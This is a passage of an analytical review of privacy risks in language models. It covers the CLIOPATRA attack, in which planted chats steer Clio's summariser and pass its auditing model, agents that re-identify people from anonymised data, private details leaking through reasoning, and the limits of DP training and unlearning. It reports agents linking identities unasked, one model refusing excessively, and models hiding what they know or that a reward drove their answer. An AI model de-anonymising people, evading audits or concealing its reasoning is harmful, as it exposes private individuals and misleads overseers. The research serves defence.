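| Models running the copy | Illness survived extraction | Correct when always guessing | Targets with a confident answer | Confident answers that were correct |
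|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 73% | 71% | 65% | 98.4% |
| Gemma | 39% | 37% | 19% | 100% |
| LLaMA | 51% | 37% | 20% | 100% |
| Claude | 49% | 34% | 17% | 100% |

The paper's abstract gives a success rate of "up to 65%" for the attack, but that figure comes from Qwen models. With Claude models, for which Anthropic wrote the instructions, the attacker had a confident answer for 17 of the 100 targets. All 17 answers were correct, whereas guessing from the personal details would have been right for only four of those people. With so few cases, the true accuracy could be as low as about 80%, but even that would be enough for a blackmailer or an insurer. Using a language model to read the descriptions, instead of a simple word search, raised the share of correct guesses with Claude from 34% to 39%.

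The minimum cluster size did not prevent this, because it protects a user only if the other chats in the cluster come from other people. If one attacker wrote all the others, the cluster is large but contains only one person's secret. Ted points out that researchers have known about this weakness of k-anonymity for decades.

The attack became much less effective as the number of chats grew, because the planted chats were less likely to end up in the same cluster as the target. In these tests the attacker knew five symptoms instead of one. With Claude models, the attacker got a confident answer for 26% of targets when the dataset had 1,000 chats, 8% when it had 10,000 and 2% when it had 100,000. Annamalai and colleagues report that the answers were still always correct at the largest size. That result covers only two of the 100 targets, which is too few to judge accuracy but enough to show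 that a large dataset did not protect everyone.

In another test, the attacker used the same method to recover API keys, the secret codes that give software access to a service, from 56 of 100 synthetic programming chats. The users in those chats had asked for the key to appear exactly as written, which probably made it easier to extract.

The copy may have been weaker than the real system in two ways. Clio requires a minimum number of separate accounts in each cluster, but the copy's published procedure checks only the number of chats. Tamkin and colleagues also report that Clio instructs the summarising model to leave out private information. The copy used the wording printed in their appendix, which omits some of the criteria. That wording includes an instruction to be as descriptive as possible, but none to leave out private information.

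### Why the auditing model found nothing

Annamalai and colleagues tested the final layer separately. They had the auditing model rate 163 cluster descriptions from which the attacker had confidently extracted an illness. It flagged none and gave 58% the top score for privacy. A newer and more capable Claude model did no better. The models' written justifications mentioned that the descriptions contained no names or places, that age and sex were common demographic details, and that the medical conditions were generic.

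These ratings are often defensible by the standard in their instructions. A description of an 18-year-old man with a stiff neck and a history of meningitis could fit many people. It would identify one of them only to a reader who already knows him and has reason to think his chat is in the data. One example in the instructions gives the top score to a summary about a user's severe suicidal thoughts, because nothing in the summary shows who the user is.

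The auditing model also reads only the finished description, and the wording doesn't show whether it summarises fifty people's chats or one person's. A more capable model would have the same difficulty unless Clio also provided the source of each detail.

Annamalai and colleagues found that Urania, a differentially private alternative that Kairouz helped to design, gave better protection. When they tested a simplified version with ε = 25, only 48% of the attacker's confident answers were correct with Claude models.

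### The 2026 pilot and its audit

When Annamalai and colleagues reported the attack, Anthropic commented on how feasible it was and acknowledged the general risk. It told them it was exploring better filtering and restrictions on access to Clio.

In 2026 Anthropic also began sharing Clio's results with outsiders. In a pilot, groups at Stanford and Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, designed their own studies, each covering about 250,000 conversations from April and May (Anthropic, 2026). The Stanford group found that in more than half of the conversations it studied, people were delegating consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Outside researchers would struggle to learn this from public datasets, which contain more casual conversations.

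The researchers never saw the private conversations. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), they wrote questions and tested them on WildChat, and Anthropic then ran the studies on its own servers. Anthropic's staff read every cluster description before sharing it, and removed or redacted between 1.8% and 3.3% of the clusters in each study. In August, Anthropic published what the researchers had received.

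Anthropic asked researchers at Imperial College London's AI Security and Privacy Lab to attack the results it planned to publish. The researchers work mainly by looking for vulnerabilities as an attacker would. Anthropic gave them the cluster descriptions due for publication and a document setting out the risks it wanted to guard against. It also gave them $1,000 in credits for using Claude and offered more. They had two weeks to re-identify users or otherwise cause one of the harms in the document, such as learning a sensitive fact about an identifiable person or linking an organisation to its private plans.

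The Imperial team could not re-identify anyone, but it linked one cluster to a popular open-source software project because the description repeated distinctive phrases from the project. Anthropic did not count this as a violation, since the link revealed nothing about an identifiable person or organisation. Anthropic still plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially and to make descriptions less likely to repeat distinctive wording.

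This is useful evidence that a skilled outsider would struggle to identify people from these particular files. The team could not test planted chats, because it received results that Clio had already produced and had no way to add to the data.

### Which attackers count

Anthropic's document assumes an outsider who knows how Clio works, has the best available AI models and can use any public source, but who works only from what Anthropic publishes. It concludes that planting conversations is possible, but that the effort would be "far out of proportion to the reward". The attacker would not know when Anthropic was collecting conversations or what question the researchers were asking. The planted conversations would also have to be picked in random sampling, form a large enough cluster with the target's conversation, and pass automated and human review.

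Sampling is probably the biggest of these obstacles. If a study samples one conversation in a thousand, the target's chat has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being included, and an attacker who needs 50 planted chats in the sample must plant about 50,000. Planting far more than necessary would also backfire, because the summarising model reads only 50 answers from each cluster and would probably miss the target's. Annamalai and colleagues' figure of 2% applies only when the target's chat is already in the data.

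They reply that the audit assumed too weak an attacker. Outside researchers, or people they know, may learn a study's design in advance, and publishing the results gives others a reason to attack. They also cite Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers illicit distillation, in which someone trains a model on Claude's answers, as evidence that malicious actors already converse with Claude on a very large scale. Tamkin and colleagues had themselves used Clio to find networks of automated accounts, which shows that people create such networks and that Anthropic can catch some.

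Anthropic has the better argument about practicality, at least for an attack on one ordinary user. But its document considers only one privacy threat from planted text, that it might push someone into a small, revealing cluster. It does not discuss planted text that steers the summarising model, which is how CLIOPATRA works. Annamalai and colleagues also tested a version meant to get past human reviewers. With Claude models it did about as well as the original, but they did not test it on actual reviewers.

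The two sides partly address different claims. The audit supports the claim that three published datasets are safe from outsiders who did not interfere with them. CLIOPATRA refutes the broader claim that Clio's design protects privacy no matter who contributes data. Ted wrote in March 2026 that Clio might not need differential privacy in practice, partly because Anthropic was not sharing the data publicly. That reason no longer applies to the studies published in August.

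For the hospital, the risk depends on who can add text to the archive. An outsider can't easily insert a forged doctor's letter. But if the hospital summarises messages sent through its website, anyone who can register as a patient can add text. The hospital would also have far fewer messages than Anthropic has conversations, and would probably summarise all of them, so sampling would offer no protection.

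### Whether the layers fail together

Several imperfect layers can give strong protection if they fail independently. In Anthropic's tests, about 1.5% of extracted answers contained private information, and the auditing model was wrong about 2% of the time. If those errors were independent, only about 3 answers in 10,000 would contain private information that the auditing model missed. On the same assumption, the auditing model would have missed about 3 of the 163 revealing descriptions when tested against CLIOPATRA, but it missed all of them.

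The assumption that Clio's layers fail independently may be roughly right for accidents. A user's name that slips through extraction will usually disappear when a model summarises fifty different chats, and if it doesn't, the auditing model would probably detect it. An attacker, however, can look for inputs that defeat every layer at once. Clio's models all follow instructions written in ordinary language and read text that ultimately comes from users. They also all treat private information mainly as names and places. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledged that private details might get through if failures were "correlated across stages", but they considered this unlikely.

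The layers still gave some protection in the CLIOPATRA experiment. With Claude models, extraction removed the illness from about half of the chats, and fewer than half of the targets ended up in a cluster with the planted chats. Together with the need for a recognisable description, this reduced the attacker's confident answers to 17 in 100. Annamalai and colleagues are right that the layers together do not guarantee privacy, but their results show that the number of people exposed depends heavily on how well each layer works.

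The most dependable obstacles to an attack don't rely on a model's judgment. Random sampling works the same way whatever a planted chat contains, and a higher minimum number of accounts forces an attacker to create more of them. Neither makes an attack impossible, and nobody has published a measurement of how much protection they give in Anthropic's live system. Anthropic could measure this by letting an outside team plant chats targeting volunteers' accounts before a real study.

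## Withholding an identity versus not working it out

When a model declines to say who a letter is about, it may or may not have worked out the name, and its reply can be the same either way. This is the worry behind the third premise of the argument against trust, that a model may identify people without any visible sign. To test the premise, we need to separate four things people might mean when they say a model "didn't identify" someone.

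- The model does not state the identity. Its answer contains no name, and no description that would let a reader find the person.
- The model does not retrieve the identity. The person's name is on none of the pages it fetches.
- The model does not represent the identity internally. Nothing in its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, stands for that particular person.
- The model could not derive the identity. It would fail even if someone asked it to try.

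Anyone who reads the model's answer can check whether it states an identity. Checking what the model retrieved requires a search log, and checking what it represents internally requires access to its activations and a way to interpret them. A record of one run can't show that a model is unable to derive an identity, because the model may not have tried.

One of these claims can be true when another is false. A model might fetch a page that names the patient but fail to identify the patient from it, or it might identify the patient from facts in its weights without fetching anything.

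### Two models, one refusal

Suppose a researcher gives two models the letter about the rowing coach and asks who she is. Both reply that they can't help identify the patient, but one has worked out her name from the junior team and the tower block, while the other hasn't tried.

At first this makes little difference to the patient, since the researcher learns nothing from either reply. If the first model does nothing else with her name, it is hard to say what she has lost. But a model can act on information it won't state. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes a model that researchers trained to reply as if the user was a woman, while denying that it knew the user's gender. Similarly, if a model had recognised the coach, other facts about her could influence its summary of her letter. If it used a search engine to find her, it also sent details of her illness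 outside the hospital.

The difference can matter later if the hospital keeps search logs or written reasoning, because the files from the model that worked out the name may contain it. Reading a letter doesn't change a model's weights, so if the hospital deletes everything except the letter and the model after each run, a thief who steals both has to work out the name from scratch, whichever model was used.

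Otroshi Shahreza (2026), in *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, tested how such material can resurface. Models received invented records of three people and a rule against giving one person's data to another. One experiment used conversations in which a model had mentioned a protected record in its reasoning but not in its answer. The record was then removed from the model's input, but the reasoning was kept, and the user asked what the model had found. Olmo 3 7B repeated part of the record in 8 of 57 conversations, though most of the other models almost never did. Outsiders can also extract private information from reasoning. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) reports recovering names and personal email addresses from the reasoning in session records that users had posted publicly, although much of the personal information belonged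 to invented people.

An auditor who sees only the two refusals can't tell the models apart. But over many letters, the pattern of refusals may reveal something about the letters' subjects. When a user asked whether another person had a mental-health diagnosis, Otroshi Shahreza found that one model, Qwen3 32B, refused for 75% of the people who had one and 25% of those who didn't. A refusal therefore tripled the odds of a diagnosis. If one patient in five has such a diagnosis, a refusal raises the probability to 43%. If a model refused to discuss only the letters whose subjects it had recognised, an attacker could tell from its refusals which patients were worth looking for. To avoid this, a model has to refuse on the basis of the request, regardless of what it has worked out.

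### What agents do when nobody asks for a name

Ko and colleagues began by repeating the two best-known attacks from before language models. For the Netflix data, they drew three samples of 1,000 subscribers and gave an agent a few of one subscriber's ratings, with some of the stars altered and the dates shifted by up to three weeks. The agent had to find the matching record using general instructions to compare films, ratings and dates, without a scoring formula. With two films, GPT-5 succeeded 79% of the time, compared with 56–60% for Narayanan and Shmatikov's algorithm. Claude 4.5 succeeded 53% of the time, and its results varied a lot between samples. With eight films, both agents and the algorithm succeeded at least 97% of the time.

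From the AOL data, the researchers removed search histories in which users seemed to have looked up their own names, then chose 40 that kept returning to the same places, jobs or interests. A Gemini agent with web access made 10 identifications that the researchers could corroborate with public evidence. Nobody has a list of the true identities, and the researchers had picked promising histories, so this isn't an estimate of how many AOL users an agent could identify. The researchers could confirm the result more firmly in a smaller test on ChatGPT conversations from their own group, which had at most 12 users. After they masked names and email addresses in 30 conversations, the agent correctly named one member.

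In all these cases, the researchers asked for a match or an identity. Their benchmark, InferLink, tests what happens when the user asks for something else. It has 60 pairs of small invented tables, one with identified people and one with anonymous records. Each table has ten rows, and exactly one person appears in both. The tables share five columns but no ID. In 20 pairs the shared columns describe personal traits or habits, such as how often a customer asks for refunds. In another 20 they describe places and times, and the last 20 mix the two.

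Ko and colleagues used each pair with three requests, for a total of 180 instances. The first asked for a harmless analysis, such as whether customers who write more reviews also spend more. The second asked the agent to find anyone who appeared in both tables. The third named a customer and asked for that customer's anonymous record. The researchers then repeated the tests, instructing the agent not to match records across the tables and to offer general statistics instead.

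| Request | Model | Linked the person | Linked, with instruction | Usefulness score | Usefulness, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless analysis | o4-mini | 40% | 5% | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Harmless analysis | GPT-5 | 13% | 0% | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Harmless analysis | Claude 4.5 | 77% | 7% | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Find a named customer | o4-mini | 72% | 20% | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Find a named customer | GPT-5 | 85% | 2% | 0.87 | 0.82 |
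| Find a named customer | Claude 4.5 | 98% | 3% | 0.99 | 0.45 |

During the harmless analysis, Claude 4.5 linked the hidden person in 70–80% of cases, depending on the kind of clue, and GPT-5 did so in 0–25%. But when the user asked it to find anyone who appeared in both tables, GPT-5 succeeded 85% of the time with the same data. Its low score on the harmless task therefore shows only that it usually didn't state an identity unless asked, not that it couldn't work one out.

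The harmless task may exaggerate how often agents link people to anonymous records in ordinary work. An agent can't complete the task from either table alone, so matching rows is a natural step, and Ko and colleagues say the dialogue in every condition elicits a guess at an identity. Still, Claude 4.5 regularly made such a link when the user had asked about something else.

The privacy instruction worked well by the benchmark's own measure, but it also made the models less useful. On harmless requests, usefulness fell by 0.05 to 0.10. When the user asked for a named customer, GPT-5's usefulness fell by only 0.05, while Claude 4.5's fell by 0.54, a drop Ko and colleagues attribute to excessive refusal.

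The benchmark counts a link only if the agent states it during the dialogue, so the near-zero scores reflect only what the agents said. An agent that matched the rows but did not disclose the result would score the same as one that never compared them.

### AgentDoxx, with and without search

Wen and Li examined what models did before answering. They built AgentDoxx, a set of 822 synthetic interviews, from public facts about real people. Human judges did no better than chance at telling these interviews apart from the ones Anthropic published. Wen and Li tested 15 configurations, each a model with a particular reasoning setting, with or without web search. Agents with search could make up to ten searches, each returning up to 15 pages. The software removed results from the Reddit forum where the real people had introduced themselves.

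Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, two models with public weights, were among the best performers with search and among the three that still named a sizeable share of the people without it. GPT-4.1 Mini named only 2.8% correctly without search. Without search, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash gave confident answers about far fewer people, but those answers were still right more than 93% of the time.

Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash often recognised the person from the interview and used the search engine to check. The search logs show that in 22% of all the interviews, Kimi K3 searched for the correct name before it had appeared in any result. In another 19%, it searched for the name only after seeing it in a result. When Wen and Li ran the model on the same interviews without search, it still identified 81% of the people it had named before seeing them in a result, but only 25% of the others. GLM-5.3 Flash showed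 almost the same pattern.

The ability also varies with how much public information there is about someone. On average, the configurations correctly and confidently identified 51% of the professors but only 6% of the actors. Wen and Li suggest that a professor's institution, subject and publications point to one person, while many actors share the same film credits.

### Six ways to prevent identification

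Wen and Li tried six protective measures on 143 of the interviews, with 12 of the configurations as attackers. They chose only interviews that at least one configuration had already identified, which explains the high success rate of 75% with no protection.

| Measure | Characters changed | Average identified |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.1% |
| Mask names and places with Presidio | 0.42% | 62.0% |
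| Reword the passages that a small trained model marked | 0.91% | 48.4% |
| Mask with Presidio, then reword | 1.50% | 45.9% |
| Delete the passages that the small model marked | 2.64% | 35.1% |
| Replace true details with plausible false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% |
| Add a privacy instruction | 0% | 21.6% |

The instruction to the model had the best average of the six measures, but it was the only one that left the interview unchanged. A different model, or the same model without the instruction, could therefore identify the person as easily as before. The other five measures remove or alter clues, which makes the identity harder for any reader to work out.

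Changing the text has limits too. After masking, at least one attacker still succeeded on 85% of the interviews. False details stopped every attacker on 44 of the 143 interviews, but some models detected the contradictions and discounted them as transcription errors.

The effect of the privacy instruction also varied widely between models. DeepSeek-V4 Flash fell from 90% to 2%. GPT-5 Mini, at its lowest reasoning setting, fell only from 62% to 58%, and Llama 4 Maverick rose from 43% to 48%. An organisation that wants to rely on such an instruction would have to test it on the exact model and settings it plans to use.

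A response can withhold a name and still identify the person. Across all 12 configurations, 989 of the 1,716 responses to the privacy instruction named nobody, but 58% of those still described the person in detail. One replaced the name with a note about privacy, then described a biochemical engineering fellow with a particular kind of lectureship at two named institutions. Anyone could search for that description, so the response arguably does state the identity.

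### What a search trajectory proves

In 37% of the 989 responses, the person's name had appeared in the search results. Nearly two-thirds of these cases came from three configurations. One was Gemini 3.1 Pro, which never named the right person under the instruction, although it named somebody else in four interviews. Its search results included the right name for 62% of the interviews, and when it withheld a name, it nearly always described the identifying evidence. GPT-5.6 Terra, at its highest reasoning setting, also never named the right person, but it retrieved the name in only 18% of the interviews and usually returned an empty answer.

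But the model may have retrieved a name without connecting it with the interview. A name counted as retrieved if it appeared anywhere in the results, and ten searches can return 150 pages. The 37% is therefore an upper bound on how often the model found the name by searching and then withheld it.

The test also encouraged retrieval. It included a conflicting request to identify the interviewee, and the software forced most configurations to search at least once. The forced search didn't have to be about the person, and one model used it to look for guidance on handling anonymised interviews. DeepSeek-V4 Flash, GLM-5.3 Flash and Kimi K3, which could choose not to search, still retrieved the name in 26–33% of the interviews.

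Some evidence suggests that models usually recognise a name they have retrieved. Without the privacy instruction, they nearly always gave the right name once it had appeared in the results. But they may read the results less carefully when told not to identify anyone.

A name in a search query is much stronger evidence that the model identified the person than a name on a page it retrieved, because the model has to choose the name before it can search for it. Without the instruction, models that searched for the right name ended with the right answer more than 99% of the time. In one of the responses that withheld the name, the model made eight queries, two of them containing the person's real name, and received eight pages naming the person. It then returned an empty list of candidates, so only the log gave any sign that it had found the name. It's hard to explain this unless the model identified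 the person and withheld the name.

A log that shows no retrieval is limited evidence that a model is protecting someone's identity. Under the privacy instruction, GPT-4.1 Mini without search retrieved nothing because it could not search, but it still named someone in 122 of the 143 interviews. It was right in nine of them, and in the rest it linked a stranger to someone else's interview.

The hospital should therefore log a model's queries as well as the pages it retrieves, and treat any patient's name in a query as a warning. The log will then contain the names the hospital was trying to remove, so it needs as much protection as the original letters.

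### Private details in written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, often in a part of the output that users don't see. An auditor might be able to tell from this reasoning whether a model has worked out a name, but the name can also leak from it.

In Otroshi Shahreza's tests, all four families of models with a reasoning mode sometimes kept a protected record out of the answer but repeated it in the reasoning. This happened in 3–49% of complete replies, depending on the model. Checking only the answers could therefore be misleading. When Qwen3 8B reasoned before answering, the share of answers that leaked a record fell from 55% to 42%, but 65% of its replies leaked one in the reasoning or the answer.

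Telling models to keep private details out of their reasoning barely helps. In one set of tests, adding this instruction made no significant difference to any model. *Leaky Thoughts* (2025) reports that when researchers told models to use placeholders, such as a label in place of an address, most did so in less than 1% of cases, and the best model did so in 5%.

These models already had the private records in their input, so they could repeat them without inferring anything. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) is closer to the hospital's problem, because its agents could reach a sensitive conclusion by combining harmless-looking fragments from several tools. Reasoning lowered the share of final answers that leaked the conclusion from 89% to 81%. In some of the cases where the final answer didn't leak the conclusion, it still appeared in the reasoning.

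A model's written reasoning can show that it named a person, but the absence of a name can't rule out that it recognised them, because written reasoning doesn't record everything that affects an answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They told Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in a system prompt that even numbers would earn a reward, then asked it for a random odd number. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward.

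### Reading attributes from activations

The claim that a model doesn't represent an identity is about its activations, so the obvious way to test it is to examine them. Researchers usually do this with a probe, a simple program trained to predict something, such as a user's age group, from the activations. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) trained probes on introductions in which users did or didn't state their demographic group. The probes reached 100% accuracy by the middle layers of each model. *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (Shrivastava and Holtzman, 2025) found that probes could often recover information that small models refused to give, such as the models' estimates for countries and occupations.

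A probe's high score may only reflect what the text already reveals. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, re-examined earlier probes for users' age, gender, education and economic status, which had been 94–98% accurate. A classifier that used only short sequences of words from the conversations, without seeing the model's activations, scored 92–98%. The people in those conversations were playing roles written to reveal the attributes. The probes' scores therefore don't establish whether the model represented the attributes.

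The evidence is weaker in less artificial conversations. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) found that probes for users' demographic groups beat simple guessing in only some of the later layers of the models it tested.

Better-designed tests can show that a model represents something beyond the wording. Garg trained a word-based classifier to tell true from false statements about the sizes of numbers, then tested it on statements about Spanish translations. It did no better than chance, while published probes tested on the same transfer from sizes to translations were right 97% of the time. A comparable test for identities would be hard to build. Researchers can collect thousands of texts by people in each age group, but a hospital can't collect thousands of texts about each patient to train a probe for that patient's name.

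Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use a method that needs no list of attributes in advance. One copy of the model turns an activation into a written description, another tries to rebuild the activation from that description, and the pair is trained to make the rebuilt activation accurate. The descriptions can reveal a user's gender or occupation where the text implies it. In one case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had answered an English message in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had guessed, well before it answered, that the user's first language was Russian. The researchers later found a possible explanation for the guess in faulty training data, where prompts had been translated into English but the replies had been left in the original language.

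This is the closest we have to direct evidence that a model can form an unstated belief about a user. The researchers also have some evidence that the descriptions reflect what drives the model's behaviour. In the experiment with odd and even numbers, they edited the descriptions so that even numbers earned a penalty, then used the difference between the original and edited descriptions to alter the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers much more often.

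The method is least reliable for specific details, which matter most here, and it often invents them. Given a passage about a historical dynasty, for example, it might name a king the passage never mentions. The researchers advise readers to trust broad themes more than particular claims, especially themes that recur across several words. "The model thinks this is a sports coach" might therefore be believable, but "the model thinks this is Jane Smith" would not be. Nobody can check such a reading, because there is no independent way to observe what the model believes.

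Accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee that a description is very informative either. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses a similar system by Chalnev, whose descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 96% of the time, but simple probes were better at classifying the same activations.

The model that writes the descriptions may also add knowledge of its own. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested two earlier methods of this type in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* On standard tests, a model that saw only the original text did at least as well as the methods that read activations. When the describing model knew something that the model being read didn't, it often reported its own knowledge. If such a tool produced the rowing coach's name, the auditor would have to find out which of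 the two models had recognised her.

None of these studies tested whether a model had silently recognised the person behind an anonymised text. They show that models can hold and use information about people that they don't state, but not how often that information includes a name. A hospital that examined a model's activations to find out would have to treat them as private data, since Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues could partly reconstruct the original text from activations.

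## Removing information or ability from the model

The fourth premise of the argument against trust is that nobody can reliably remove a model's ability to identify people. To identify someone, a model can use general reasoning to connect facts in its weights with facts in the letter or in search results. It might have learned in training that a certain woman coaches junior rowers, then find in a search result that she lives in a tower block with a broken lift. To connect her with an anonymised letter, it still has to infer that these details match the person in the letter.

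The hospital can withhold search results, but some models in Wen and Li's tests named people without them, so facts stored in the model can also help identify people. Developers can keep many of these facts out of a model or try to remove them later. Removing general reasoning, however, would impair almost everything else the model does.

### Training with noise

A model learns in many steps. At each step, software calculates a gradient for each example in a batch of training data. The gradient lists the weight changes that would help the model predict that example. The software then averages the gradients and adjusts the weights slightly. An unusual example, such as the only web page that mentions somebody's illness, can have a very large gradient and a lasting effect on the weights.

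Differentially private training limits that trace. The standard method, DP-SGD, works like this:

1. The software measures the length of each example's gradient and shrinks any that exceed a limit, c. If c is 1, it divides a gradient of length 5 by 5 and leaves one of length 0.4 alone.
2. It adds up the clipped gradients, then adds a random number to every entry in the total. These numbers come from a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ × c.
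3. It divides the result by the number of examples in the batch and adjusts the weights.
4. An accounting program works out the total ε and δ from the amount of noise, the number of steps and the chance that any one example enters a batch.

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Privacy Variance*, give the formula for the noisy average. With b examples in a batch and gᵢ for the gradient of example i, it is:

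average = (1/b) × [ Σ gᵢ / max(1, ‖gᵢ‖/c) + noise ]

No example can contribute more than c to the sum, so the noise makes it hard to tell whether any particular example was included. Developers usually choose ε and δ first, then use the accounting program to find the σ they need.

In 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a model with a billion weights that was then the largest open model trained this way from the start. In *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Sinha (2026) still used it as the main evidence that the method works at production scale. Its training report, *VaultGemma* (2025), gives an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Leaving δ aside, this means that studying the model can multiply someone's odds that a particular passage was in the training data by at most 7.4.

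This protection needs an enormous amount of data at each training step. The noise across a billion weights has a total length about 19,000 times the limit for a single gradient, so it would overwhelm the gradients from a small batch. Google used batches of about 518,000 passages for 100,000 steps. Google Research's announcement, *VaultGemma*, adds that the noise makes training less stable and much more expensive.

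The model also performs worse. The table compares its scores with those of a similarly sized Gemma model without the noise and those of GPT-2, from 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

The general-knowledge score fell most, as expected, since those questions depend on stored facts. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) had the models write encyclopaedia articles on scientific topics. About 40% of VaultGemma's statements were correct, compared with 50% of Gemma 3's. VaultGemma did no better than GPT-2, although its training data probably included the original articles and GPT-2's could not have. When VaultGemma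 had not learned a fact, it often wrote something false instead of leaving it out, which would be a serious fault in a model that rewrites medical letters.

To test privacy, Google took about a million passages from the training data, gave the model 50 tokens from each and checked whether it continued with the next 50. All the Gemma models without the noise sometimes did, but VaultGemma never did, even approximately. This is good evidence that VaultGemma doesn't copy out its training data, though the test would not detect a fact the model stated in different words.

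### Protecting a passage or a person

VaultGemma's guarantee applies to a sequence of 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words. Google's software split long documents into several sequences and could include the same document up to seven times. Each copy counts as a separate sequence under the guarantee, with an ε of 2. These values add up, so a one-sequence document that appears seven times has a total ε of 14, which means an attacker's odds could rise by a factor of up to 1.2 million.

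The allowance δ grows even faster. For a person who appears in 13 sequences, the standard calculation gives a δ above 1, which means there is no guarantee. A more careful analysis of the noise might give a lower δ, but the published guarantee is not useful for anyone whose details appear on more than a few pages.

A larger unit would help, but no unit fits language well, as Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022) explain in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* In their example, Alice texts Bob about her divorce, and Bob then tells Charlie. If the unit is everything Alice wrote, Bob's messages still reveal the divorce. If it is the whole conversation between Alice and Bob, Bob's conversation with Charlie still reveals it. They also found a real case, an email in which an employee of the energy company Enron sent a colleague his wife's social security number.

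Brown and colleagues also reject the idea that a fact becomes less private as more people mention it. More than 300 journalists wrote to each other about the Panama Papers, a leak of offshore financial records, for a year before they published anything. The subject was secret all that time, but a model trained on their emails could have learned it from hundreds of different people. The researchers conclude that developers should train language models only on text that people meant for the public.

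The weakness matters less for re-identification than it might seem. Private training meaningfully protects a rowing coach who appears in one or two local news stories. It does very little for a professor who appears on hundreds of web pages, but people expect a model to know who the professor is, and that knowledge is harmful mainly when someone gives the model an anonymised text the professor wrote.

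Ramesh and colleagues measured how often a fact has to appear before a model learns it. They trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of imaginary countries, in 15 passes through the data. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once in each pass. With ε at 30, it learned only those that appeared 60 times in each pass, and with ε at 13 or below it learned none. The training set was tiny, which made the noise unusually damaging. VaultGemma learned some facts at a much lower ε because it had far more text. Still, the experiment suggests that private training mostly removes rare facts, which include most of what a model could know about an ordinary patient.

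A low ε limits how much a model can leak, but two models with the same ε may leak very different amounts. Hu and colleagues trained Llama 2, an open model from Meta, on invented profiles of authors. They tried 60 combinations of batch size, number of steps and learning rate, adjusting the noise to give the same ε each time, and discarded the models that had learned poorly. They then asked the remaining models what genre each author wrote in. With ε at 8, some models could name the right genre for more than 80% of the authors, while others could do so for very few.

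None of these models broke the guarantee. An ε of 8 is loose, and the data contained several paraphrases of each profile, which counted as separate records. But the result means a regulator can't test one model, find it safe at ε = 8 and then approve every model with the same or a lower ε. Hu and colleagues also found that tuning the settings for usefulness often increased leakage.

A hospital could use private training to adapt an existing model to its own letters. This would limit what the model could reveal from them. It would not affect anything the model had learned earlier, which is true of private fine-tuning in general, according to Google's report.

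### Removing facts after training

A hospital that wants a much stronger model than VaultGemma will probably have to use one trained without noise. Machine unlearning is an attempt to remove the influence of particular data from such a model. According to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), exact unlearning produces a model that nobody could distinguish from one trained without the data. In practice this means retraining, which costs too much for large language models. Approximate methods adjust the existing weights instead. A simple one trains the model to predict the unwanted text badly, while continuing ordinary training on other text to limit the damage.

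After approximate unlearning, a model may stop answering questions about a person because it no longer contains the facts, or because it no longer produces them in response to the usual questions. Researchers try to recover the facts to find out which.

One way to undo unlearning is to round the model's weights, which companies often do to save memory. *QUAIL* (2026) explains that rounding can erase the changes made by unlearning, because unlearning tends to change each weight only a little. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.54 and the company then rounds to the nearest tenth, both values become 0.5. When this happens to enough weights, the rounded model is almost the same as a rounded copy of the original, and the removed facts return. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) points out that this takes no special prompts or further training, so a company could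 do it by accident.

This particular weakness looks fixable. *Fast Unlearning at Scale* and *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) each propose a method that largely survives rounding to 4 bits per weight. Both papers tested their methods on specific collections of news and books, so their results don't show that the methods would survive other kinds of attack.

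Further training can also restore erased facts. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) studied this in a simplified setting where the facts were logical clauses. Even training on unrelated clauses could bring back an erased one, mainly by moving the weights back along the path the erasure had taken. If large models behave the same way, a hospital could undo a developer's unlearning by adapting the model to a harmless task.

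An attacker may be able to recover supposedly removed knowledge without changing the model's weights. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) did this by adding phrases to the prompt to emphasise key words connected with that knowledge. This is the most worrying result for anonymisation, because a patient's letter already contains many words connected with the patient.

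Testing whether unlearning has worked is difficult even without an attack. The obvious test compares the model with one retrained without the data, and *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?* (2025) found that an adversary could tell the two apart. But a difference doesn't prove that private information remains. *New framework for auditing machine unlearning* (Ribero, 2026) shows that two models trained on the same safe data can differ just because they used different batch sizes, so a test that requires the models to match would fail both.

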